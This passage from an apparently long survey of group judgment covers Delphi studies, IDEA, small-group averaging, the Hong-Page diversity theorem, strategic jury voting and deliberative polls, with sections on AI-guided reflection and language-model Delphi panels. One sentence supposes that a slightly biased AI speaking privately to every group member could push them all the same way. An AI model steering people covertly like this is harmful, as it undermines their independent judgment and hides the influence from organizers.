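| E | 2,600 | A similar library nearby had 2,500 in its first month | 2,600 |
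| F | 3,000 | | 2,700 |
| G | 6,000 | The city library had 6,000 | 3,200 |

The median rises from 2,000 to 2,300, and the middle half of the answers narrows from 1,500–3,000 to 2,000–2,700. If 2,400 people visit, the median's error has fallen from 400 to 100. In that case, E, who didn't move, started closest to the truth, and the person who moved most, G, started furthest from it.

The median improved because E's reason gave people a better target than the middle of the group. If everyone had ignored the reasons and moved halfway to the first median, the middle half would have narrowed almost as much, to a width of 750, but the median would have stayed at 2,000. A version of Delphi that asks only people outside the middle half to explain their answers might never have collected E's reason, because E was inside the middle half.

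Before the library opens, the town can tell that the answers have moved closer together, but not whether the median has become more accurate. If only 1,600 people visit, the median will have gone from 400 too high to 700 too high, and the middle half of the answers will have contained the true number in the first round but not in the second.

### Against meetings and against averages

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports early experiments at RAND in 1968, in which 14 groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to factual questions of the kind found in almanacs. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while Delphi feedback made it more accurate. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it.

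In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright counted how often Delphi had won in experiments.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining private answers without any exchange | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving out ties, a method with no real advantage would win at least 12 of 14 comparisons less than 1% of the time, but at least five of six about 11% of the time. The case against ordinary discussion is even weaker if we count only experiments that measured the accuracy of numerical judgments. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) did this in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* and were left with three wins, one loss and two ties. These counts also don't show how large Delphi's advantage was.

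Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In a 1973 experiment, David Gustafson and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a person of a given height was male. Estimate-talk-estimate was more accurate than both ordinary discussion and Delphi, and Delphi feedback sometimes made estimates worse. But Graefe and Armstrong cite two later studies that found no difference between estimate-talk-estimate and Delphi.

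Graefe and Armstrong's experiment compared four methods, using 227 students in 44 groups, 11 for each method. The groups answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900. Some groups met and agreed on answers. Others used a two-round Delphi with written comments. A third set used estimate-talk-estimate, which Graefe and Armstrong call the nominal group technique. The rest used a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

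| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions on which it clearly beat meetings | Questions on which it clearly did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | 7.21 | | |

The overall differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. Only Delphi reliably improved on the plain average of its members' first guesses, and the gain was modest. The experiment may understate the value of structure, because the students had no bosses to defer to and no special knowledge to pool. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in real organizations but didn't test this.

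The students rated estimate-talk-estimate best on almost every measure, including how cooperative and effective it felt. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their answers. When methods are this similar in accuracy, an organization might reasonably choose one that people enjoy, since they may be more willing to accept the result.

Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate give members equal weight in the final answer, which wastes expertise if the group can tell who has it. The teaching notes *Improving deliberation* describe an experiment in which Janet Sniezek had groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Delphi reduced the error by 2.3% relative to the average of the members' private forecasts, and discussion to consensus reduced it by 0.8%. Groups that discussed whom to trust and then submitted that member's forecast reduced it by 7.5%. The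 chosen members moved towards their group's average, which raised their error by 8.5%, so these groups would have done better if those members had kept their original forecasts. The experiment used one small forecasting task, so it doesn't show that groups can usually identify their best member.

### Tests of IDEA

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish divers would count on a particular reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email over ten days. The researchers could later check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions against real measurements.

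Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved slightly. On the study's error scale, where lower is better, the typical individual scored 0.042 before discussion. Averaging the first guesses within each group reduced the error to about 0.032, and averaging the second guesses reduced it to 0.027. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from averaging the guesses made before discussion.

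The groups' ranges also improved. Hemming and colleagues had adjusted them so that 80% of them should contain the truth. In the typical group, 69% of the ranges did so before discussion and 77% afterwards, without becoming wider on average.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used IDEA to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Five groups of five judged 25 findings, spending about 15 minutes on private research and 15 minutes on discussion for each. The participants made 625 judgments before discussion and 625 after. Of the later judgments, 254 were closer to the truth, 121 were further away and 250 hadn't changed. On average, judgments moved about 3 percentage points closer to the truth. The average of the participants' final predictions was on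 the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

Neither study included people who revised their answers without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Becker's control groups revised their estimates alone and didn't reliably improve, which suggests that rethinking isn't the whole explanation, but those groups answered simpler questions.

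### Why second answers improve

A group's answer can improve between rounds if less accurate members revise their answers more than accurate ones. Dalkey found that the size of a person's revision depended on how far their first answer was from both the group's median and the truth. Nobody knew the truth, so people with good answers presumably had some sense that they had grounds for them. Becker found the same pattern in networks where people saw only numbers.

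Hemming and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the accuracy of people's first answers and how much they changed them. Participants revised their best guess on only about three of the 13 questions, and many of the revisions seem to have corrected specific mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then realized the error and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Another had thought the reef was closer to a different town. Comparing answers can expose mistakes like these even if nobody makes a persuasive argument.

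Reasons help people decide whether to change their estimates at all. If E in the library example had reported only 2,600, the others would have had no basis for trusting it more or less than F's 3,000. Prediction markets have this weakness, because traders can see a price change without learning why someone bought or sold. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that this may be why their markets did poorly, although the students also found trading difficult.

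### Where these protocols fail

Agreement in a Delphi panel is not evidence of accuracy. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers usually converge strongly from round to round, which can happen because members have learned something or because they feel out of step. Anonymity doesn't remove the second cause, since everyone can still see where the majority stands, and Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) warn in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that Delphi may lead to conformity. Requiring a panel to continue until it agrees gives tired members another reason to give in.

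The spread of the first answers is a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of the final ones. In Dalkey's 1968 experiments, errors were larger on questions where the first answers were more spread out. An organizer should therefore report both spreads, not just that the panel reached consensus.

Drop-out can look like a change of mind. If A and B leave the library panel after the first round, the median rises from 2,000 to 2,600 even though nobody has revised an estimate. Drop-out was 24% in the reef study, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that it has exceeded 90% in some Delphi studies. Hemming and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only people who had completed both rounds. They also found that those who left had been no less accurate at the start than those who stayed. On a contentious question, however, the people who leave may be the ones who think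 the others aren't listening.

Delphi also gives its organizer a lot of power. Members know only what is in the summary, so an organizer who leaves out E's reason can change the result without altering any answers. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* notes that summarizing comments from a large panel over several rounds is a lot of work and may introduce bias. Graefe and Armstrong's software avoided much of this problem by showing members every estimate and comment. That works for five people and a few comments, but a panel of a hundred would need a summary. The organizer could at least publish the original comments so that members can check the summary against them.

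Finally, written rounds slow down argument. In a conversation, someone who says that 91 is prime can hear "7 times 13" a second later. In a Delphi study, the correction arrives with the next summary, and a follow-up question has to wait for the one after that. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months. Delphi is therefore a poor choice for problems with demonstrable answers if the members can meet. Estimate-talk-estimate and IDEA keep the private judgments but allow discussion between them, which again lets talkativeness and visible status influence the group. For numerical estimates, experiments haven't clearly shown whether that influence does more harm than slow argument.

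### Reflecting with an AI first

A private stage usually asks people only to record what they think. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether an AI could help them examine their views before a discussion. The experiment had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three and ran as follows:

1. Participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and recorded their position.
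2. They spent seven minutes chatting with an AI, writing down their thoughts alone or watching an unrelated video. The AI asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not try to change anyone's mind. The people who wrote alone answered similar questions.
3. They recorded their position again, then discussed the policy anonymously by text.

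The researchers scored each discussion on features such as how well people justified their claims and whether they treated counterarguments with respect. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the AI scored above the typical group that had watched the video. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. This is roughly what the argumentative theory of reasoning would predict.

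The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. But just 88 groups had no opposing views, and most of them discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

People who talked to the AI also reconsidered earlier. About 30% of them changed their position on a seven-point scale while talking to it, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, total change was about the same in all three conditions. The direction of change didn't differ either, which is some evidence that the AI wasn't steering people towards its own view.

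Li and colleagues measured the quality of discussion and did not test whether any group reached a better answer. The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores could have favored a style it had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against those of another model and, for 108 messages, against human judgment, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

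Groups that use such an AI should record each member's first judgment before the conversation starts, as Li and colleagues did. A slightly biased AI that talks to every member in private can push them all the same way, and their later judgments will look independent when they aren't.

### Delphi panels of language models

Language models don't drop out or take months to reply, so researchers have begun to use them as Delphi panelists. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a model different expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and had another copy summarize their answers between rounds. When panels predicted how often various AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks, the two strongest models' predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. But these tests used only one round, so they don't show whether the exchange between rounds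 improves the estimates.

In a separate test of the exchange, on estimates of ransomware risk, feedback removed most of the difference between roles but little of the difference between models. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Roles therefore added little lasting variety, which is a concern for studies like *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which ran a Delphi with 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all played by one small OpenAI model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first round and by disagreement between different models, because feedback makes the final spread too narrow.

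Lorenz and Fritz also found a mistake that more rounds might not have fixed. The briefing for one question said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five panelists on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000). A summary of the panel's answers would have made the one panelist who had read the question correctly look like the outlier. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the mistake by reading the panelists' reasons, and after they reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to those of human experts.

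Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested directly whether a second round helps. Groups of three AI models forecast 202 real events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. A standard measure of error fell by about 4% in groups of three different models with the same background information, but it didn't fall, and may have risen slightly, in groups of three copies of one model. The gain for mixed groups is tentative because it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the study's four comparisons.

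Simulated panels also make it easy to fix the stopping point in advance. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ended after a set number of rounds, whether or not the panelists agreed. This rule is sensible when the panelists are copies of one model, because their answers can converge quickly without any new information.

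## Group size, mix of views and decision rules

Under any protocol, organizers have to decide how many people to include, how varied the group should be, and how many members must agree.

### Many small conversations

A thousand people can't hold one useful conversation, but they can hold two hundred. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tried this with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires:

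1. Everyone privately answered eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each.
2. Groups of five had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them.
3. Everyone privately answered all eight questions again.

The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. On the four questions that nobody discussed, second guesses improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the result.

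Four groups can beat 1,400 individuals because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone tends to guess too low, the average of a million guesses will be too low as well. For independent answers,

typical error = √(shared error² + spread² / number of answers)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose people guess the Eiffel Tower 60 metres too low on average, with a spread of 150 metres. Averaging 1,400 guesses removes nearly all the spread but leaves the 60 metres. Now suppose that discussion cuts the shared error to 20 metres, and that the groups' answers have a spread of 60. One group is typically off by 63 metres, which is no better than the crowd, but the average of four groups is off by only 36.

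This works only if the groups stay apart. If they overheard one another and their errors correlated at 0.5, the average of the four would be off by about 51 metres. Navajas and colleagues found a similar effect within groups, where members' estimates converged as they talked. The average of second guesses from people in different groups had 26% less error than the average of the same number from people who had talked to each other. An organizer who can collect only a few final answers should therefore take one from each group.

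Discussion can reduce a shared error because members often know different parts of a calculation. Suppose a group has to estimate how many goals were scored at the 2014 football World Cup. One member remembers that there were 64 matches, another thinks two or three goals per match is typical, and together they get about 160, close to the actual total of 171. Navajas and colleagues also tested whether groups were just applying a simple rule to their members' first guesses, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules the researchers tried.

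Groups in the experiment discussed only four questions, all with numerical answers, and the main comparisons use only the 280 groups with complete data, out of up to 946. Groups that worked well together may have been more likely to fill in every answer. But Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 groups of students, and the average of four of those groups was again more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first guesses. Every group had five members, so the experiment can't show whether groups of three or ten would have done better.

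Separate groups also can't use what other groups know. Suppose a hundred people are asked whether 91 is prime, and 5% of people would notice that it is 7 times 13. If all hundred are in one room, almost certainly at least one of them will notice, and that person can convince the rest. If they split into 20 groups of five, only four or five groups are likely to find the answer, and the others will outvote them.

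Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish two reasons why a group's judgment falls short of the best possible one. Its members may lack some of the evidence, which a larger group helps to fix. They may also fail to use evidence that some of them hold, and then discussion helps. In their example with five sources, where each person finds each source 20% of the time, five people find an average of 3.4 sources between them and 20 people find 4.9. Two pieces of evidence can also be uninformative alone but conclusive together, which groups holding only one piece each cannot discover separately. Organizers could record each group's answer before the groups compare reasons, so that the independent answers are still available if the larger discussion goes wrong.

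### Diversity and ability

In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns people who take turns improving a solution. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Each person can improve some solutions but gets stuck on others.

| Starting from | Iris reaches | Hugo reaches | Petra reaches |
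|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Iris is the best of the three, but two people who think exactly like Iris would still get stuck on 3. Hugo and Petra always reach 4, because Petra can get to 3 and Hugo can get from 3 to 4.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a big enough group picked at random from a large enough pool of candidates will almost certainly do better than an equally big group of the best individuals. They assumed that everyone scores solutions in the same way and never makes one worse. They also assumed that nobody can always reach the best solution alone, but that for any other solution, there is someone who can improve it.

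The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. One problem is that their theorem in effect compares one person with everybody. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best person, so a group of them does no better than that person alone. The random group is big enough to include every kind of thinker, and the theorem already assumes that, for any imperfect solution, someone can improve it. Thompson also pointed out that the original version needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer.

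Defenders reply that the missing condition is easy to add and that copies aren't essential. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which no two problem-solvers were the same, and random groups still tended to beat groups of the best. Thompson attributed this to the benefits of randomness, but in 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer argued from further simulations that diversity was responsible. Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. Hong and Page had used problems in which the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated. When good solutions tended to lie near other good ones, so that expertise carried over from one part of the problem to another, groups of the best often beat random groups.

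Thompson seems right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diverse groups to able ones. The example with Iris still supports a more modest point, that the most useful person to add to a group is the one who can do what the others can't, and that person may not be the next most able individual.

Hong and Page's result also depends on group members scoring solutions the same way. A member who preferred the current solution to one the others scored higher would have no reason to switch, and might switch back if someone else made the change. The theorem is about diverse methods of solving problems, so it can't show that a group benefits from diverse values.

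Experiments give the most support to diversity of evidence, but only when members share what they know. Cappella, Zhang and Price (2017) similarly conclude in their review, *Collective Intelligence*, that groups can decide more intelligently when members start with different opinions and knowledge and express them. In hidden-profile experiments, members often fail to do so. The evidence for diversity of methods comes mostly from simulations, although some real groups solve the card task by combining two members' partial insights. Diversity of values can protect a group from the extremes that like-minded groups sometimes reach, but this doesn't show that it improves accuracy.

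Demographic diversity is different from these, though it may bring some of them with it. In 2006, the psychologist Samuel Sommers compared all-white mock juries with racially mixed ones. The mixed juries discussed more facts of the case and made fewer factual mistakes. White jurors also raised more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries, so the improvement didn't come only from different information contributed by Black jurors. People may prepare more carefully when they expect others to disagree.

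### How unanimity can convict the innocent

Members with different values may also have a reason to mislead one another, and the decision rule affects how strong that reason is. Even when everyone wants the same thing, the rule can affect whether people vote for what they believe.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring unanimity to convict may not be safe for a defendant if jurors vote strategically, although it looks like the safest rule because a single juror can prevent a conviction. Suppose 12 jurors vote without talking, and anything short of 12 guilty votes means acquittal. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror has an independent impression that is right 70% of the time. Each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence.

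Suppose a juror has the impression that the defendant is innocent. If a conviction must be unanimous, that juror's vote makes a difference only when the other 11 vote guilty. If they are voting on their impressions, there are then 11 impressions of guilt against one of innocence, so the defendant is almost certainly guilty and the juror should vote guilty too. But if everyone reasoned this way, all 12 would vote guilty whatever they had seen, and the votes would contain no information.

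The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with an impression of innocence vote guilty just often enough that the other 11 votes, combined with their own impression, leave guilt and innocence equally likely. If *s* is the probability that they do so and *p* is the accuracy of each impression, then

(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)s]¹¹ = p × [(1 − p) + ps]¹¹

The first square brackets contain the chance that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, and the second contain the same chance for an innocent one. With p = 0.7, *s* is about 82%, and all 12 jurors vote to convict an innocent defendant 21% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other jury sizes and compares the results with a simple majority (two of three, four of six or seven of 12).

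| Jurors | Unanimity: innocent convicted | Unanimity: guilty acquitted | Majority: innocent convicted | Majority: guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 19% | 48% | 7% | 26% |
| 12 | 21% | 48% | 4% | 12% |

Under a unanimity rule, adding jurors makes convicting an innocent defendant more likely. If 12 jurors each voted for what they believed, they would convict an innocent defendant about once in two million trials, but they would also acquit nearly 99% of guilty defendants.

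### What talking changes

Real jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) examines what happens if they first take a non-binding straw poll. If they all require the same amount of evidence to convict, nobody gains by lying in the poll. Everyone then knows all 12 impressions, agrees on the verdict and votes for it. In the example above, unanimity then gives the same results as majority rule, with 4% of innocent defendants convicted and 12% of guilty ones acquitted.

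Coughlan also considered mistrials, in which a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. A vote to acquit can then also matter when the other 11 jurors all favour acquittal. A juror who asks when their vote would matter therefore no longer has to assume that everyone else saw signs of guilt.

Jurors have more reason to lie when they require different amounts of evidence to convict. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, imagine three jurors with one private clue each. Two are cautious and would convict only if all three clues pointed to guilt. The third would convict if even one did. Suppose the third juror's clue points to innocence. Under unanimity, what that juror says changes the verdict only if the other two clues both point to guilt. In that case, the juror wants a conviction and can get one by claiming that the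 clue points to guilt. Lying is also safe, because the juror can still block a conviction if they end up preferring acquittal.

Under majority rule, lying can backfire if jurors don't know how cautious the others are. A false report of guilt might win over two cautious jurors, or it might lead two less cautious ones to convict when all three clues point to innocence. If clues are right 70% of the time, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula implies that honesty is best for everyone when each juror has a 43% to 57% chance of being cautious. If clues are right 90% of the time, the range widens to 26% to 74%. They prove more generally that a unanimity rule encourages full honesty only if everyone knows that they would all agree after sharing the evidence. They also conclude that asking people to declare their biases before a discussion can discourage honesty, which is another reason, along with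 the hidden-profile experiments, to share facts before preferences.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves that if a group can discuss a decision in any way before voting, all voting rules short of unanimity make the same outcomes possible. The group settles on a verdict during the discussion, and everyone then votes for it. Under any of these rules, one person can't change the result by voting differently, so nobody has a reason to try. Unanimity makes fewer outcomes possible because one person can still block the verdict.

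The proof is correct, but it shows only which outcomes are possible. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that it relies on everyone voting the same way, even people who dislike the verdict. Real dissenters often vote against a majority they can't stop, and two rules that allow the same outcomes may still lead groups to different ones.

Experiments support parts of each argument. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three and six vote on a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity and without discussion, people whose evidence pointed to innocence still voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts 31% and 65%. People voted strategically, but less than predicted in the larger groups. If those with evidence of guilt always vote to convict,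 the observed rates imply that groups of three convict an innocent defendant 17% of the time and groups of six only 7%, contrary to the theory's prediction that larger groups do worse. When participants could hold a straw poll, most voted honestly in it, though not quite as often as Coughlan's model predicts.

In 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv published a more realistic test, in which groups of nine could chat freely before voting. Without discussion, simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity led to clearly different outcomes. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly told the truth about their evidence, even when their interests conflicted. They were more honest than the theory predicts, but they were playing for small sums with strangers. People with careers or large contracts at stake might be more willing to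 mislead.

The order of voting can also matter. In theory, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result holds whether jurors vote at the same time or in turn, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people behaved significantly differently in the two cases.

### What juries do

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 American criminal juries for their 1966 book *The American Jury*. When the first ballot was split, juries with a guilty majority convicted 86% of the time, and those with a not-guilty majority acquitted 91% of the time. Juries therefore usually adopt the view their majority held at first, as groups tend to do on questions whose answers are hard to prove.

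Jury discussion may still be useful, because jurors often talk before the first ballot and some may already have changed their minds by then. The majority may also prevail because it has the better case. Still, the figures are some reason for a group to be careful about when it holds its first open vote, since people who have just declared a position may feel that they have to defend it.

For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12 and randomly assigned them to reach a verdict with 12, ten or eight votes. They noticed two styles of discussion. Verdict-driven juries voted early, and their members then argued for a verdict, citing whatever evidence supported it. Evidence-driven juries had more thorough discussions. They began by working out what had happened and voted later, so jurors could mention a fact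 without taking a side.

Hastie and colleagues didn't assign juries to a style, so more careful jurors may have chosen to start with the evidence. The effects of the decision rule are more certain. Juries that had to be unanimous talked for nearly twice as long as those that needed eight votes, and they covered the evidence more thoroughly. When unanimity wasn't required, juries tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, and people in small minorities spoke less. The experiment on women's speaking time likewise found that unanimity protects people who are outnumbered. But unanimity doesn't always make groups take longer. Gerardi and Yariv cite an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan in which groups solving a statistical problem and a monetary policy puzzle took about as long whether or not they had to be unanimous.

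Gerardi and Yariv cite a 1998 survey in which 30 US state court systems allowed non-unanimous verdicts in civil cases. Diamond, Rose and Murphy, in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, studied recordings of real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors can decide a case. They found reason to doubt the trend away from unanimity, since a majority with enough votes can stop listening to the others. The strategic models leave out this advantage of unanimity because they treat the evidence as fixed and cover only who will reveal it. On a real jury, the rule also affects how hard people look for evidence and how long they have to listen.

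### When to record disagreement

Pressing for agreement makes sense while members still have evidence or arguments that the others haven't considered. After that, it mostly favors whoever can hold out longest. Some people will give in without being persuaded, as many did in Asch's experiments. Others will compromise. In *Twelve Angrier Men*, Curci (2019) cites legal scholars who attribute compromise verdicts to jurors' urge to compromise and to outside pressure to reach a decision. If half the jurors think the defendant committed murder and half think he did nothing, they may convict him of manslaughter, which none of them believes he committed.

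A record of disagreement is most useful when it could change what someone does next. Suppose a hospital asks five doctors how likely it is that a patient has a disease, and they report an average of 70%. All five may think 70%, or three may be certain and two may think 25%. In the second case, the doctors have probably seen or interpreted something differently, and the hospital should find out what before it treats the patient.

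Groups should also record disagreement when members accept the same facts but differ over which mistakes are worse. The three jurors in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example may still disagree after seeing more evidence, because they differ over how much evidence a conviction needs. Reporting that disagreement, instead of hiding it in a unanimous report, would let whoever is responsible for the standard of proof choose it openly.

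When a decision can't wait for agreement, a group can vote and publish the minority's reasons, as appeals courts do with dissenting opinions. The main risk is that members who know from the start that they can write a dissent will stop trying to persuade one another. A group can reduce this risk by discussing the question until nobody has a new reason to offer, then voting privately, and only then inviting dissents.

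## Judging improvement when there is no known right answer

On questions of value, there is no known answer to score a group against. Suppose a citizens' panel has to decide how far a country should restrict gambling. Some members think adults should be free to waste their own money, while others think the state should protect gamblers and their families. The panel can check how much people lose and how many fall into debt, but nothing that happens later will show how much liberty is worth giving up for a given gain in welfare.

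Philosophers disagree about what would make the panel's verdict right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, the panel can be wrong even if everyone accepts its verdict forever, and the only problem is that nobody can look up the answer. Others hold that a verdict is right because people would accept it under good conditions, such as full information and calm reflection, so the panel is wrong if it reaches a different one.

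Realists treat a good discussion as evidence about the truth, so if many groups separately reached the same verdict, that would give them some reason to believe it. People who tie value to endorsement think the conditions of the discussion help define the right verdict. They have to say which conditions are good without appealing to the verdicts those conditions produce, which is hard to do without circular reasoning. Both sides can agree that a panel has gone wrong if it relies on a false figure or contradicts itself.

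### Knowledge and reasons

Organizers can measure factual knowledge with a quiz before and after the discussion. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues report that participants in deliberative polls improved their scores by an average of 22 percentage points. Cappella and colleagues use a measure called argument repertoire, which counts the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and for the opposite one. This count rises after people discuss an issue. Because it ignores whether the reasons are accurate, Cappella and colleagues recommend combining it with a quiz.

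A panel can do well on both measures while its judgment gets worse. If its briefing contains fifty true facts about the tax revenue from casinos and none about debt, members will learn a lot but end up with a more one-sided view. Cappella and colleagues suggest the pooled opinion of experts as a further standard. That works for predicting the effects of a limit on gambling losses, but economists have no special authority on how much freedom matters.

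Knowledge matters only if people use it, so another standard is whether their conclusions respond to reasons. Researchers could test this by telling half of the panels that a limit on losses greatly reduces addiction and the other half that it has little effect. Panels that respond to reasons should support the limit more in the first case, while changing the order of speakers should make no difference. Trouche and colleagues ran a similar check when they altered the Linda puzzle so that the argument no longer worked. The check is harder to run on questions of value, because people disagree about which differences should matter.

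People can also respond to reasons too readily. A clever speaker might lead a panel through ten plausible steps to the conclusion that gamblers' children deserve no help. Members who accept the conclusion because they can't find the flaw have responded to every reason they heard, but a member who says "there must be a mistake somewhere" may well have better judgment, despite responding to fewer reasons.

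### Agreement and conformity

Agreement is easy to measure. List and colleagues square the share of people who favor each option and add up the squares, which gives the chance that two people picked at random have the same first choice. If ten of a panel's 15 members want to ban gambling and five don't, the figure is 0.56. If all 15 end up wanting a ban, it is 1.

Agreement can't count as improvement by itself, because it can rise when people give in without learning anything, just as it can when they hear a good argument. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* describes research showing that people adjust their moral beliefs to fit what they take to be the group's norms. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, people's answers on trade unions and civil liberties moved towards those of strangers who had given no reasons.

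A group can also improve while agreeing less. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* reports on 15 New Zealanders who heard experts on both sides and deliberated over four days about whether to legalize assisted dying. By the end, their views were firmer and more divided. Some jurors who had been unsure or supportive became strongly opposed, while others who had been unsure or moderately supportive became strongly supportive. If they understood the issue better by then, their lack of agreement would be a poor reason to call the jury a failure.

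### Disagreeing along one line

Deliberation that doesn't end in agreement can still leave a group with disagreements that a vote can settle. Suppose three members of the gambling panel rank three policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | No restrictions | Limit on losses | Ban |
| Sami | Limit on losses | Ban | No restrictions |
| Tara | Ban | No restrictions | Limit on losses |

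Rosa and Tara prefer no restrictions to a limit, Rosa and Sami prefer a limit to a ban, and Sami and Tara prefer a ban to no restrictions. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each person's ranking is consistent. Social scientists call this a majority cycle. If the chair holds a vote between two policies and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the outcome by choosing the order.

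Tara's ranking causes the cycle. The policies range from no restrictions, through a limit, to a ban, and she prefers both extremes to the limit, perhaps because she thinks a limit would make gambling look respectable without helping anyone. Suppose the discussion convinces her that limits do help, so that she now ranks a ban first, a limit second and no restrictions last. The limit then beats each of the other policies by two votes to one, so the cycle disappears even though all three members still have different first choices.

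The new rankings are single-peaked, meaning the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite then beats every other option. People also can't gain by misreporting their preferences when the group chooses that option.

List and colleagues tested whether deliberation has this effect, using 13 questions from nine deliberative polls. For each question, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share of participants whose rankings fitted it.

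| Public attention to the issue | Number of questions | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as how towns should share tax revenue | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate, on broad goals for electricity supply | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 75% |

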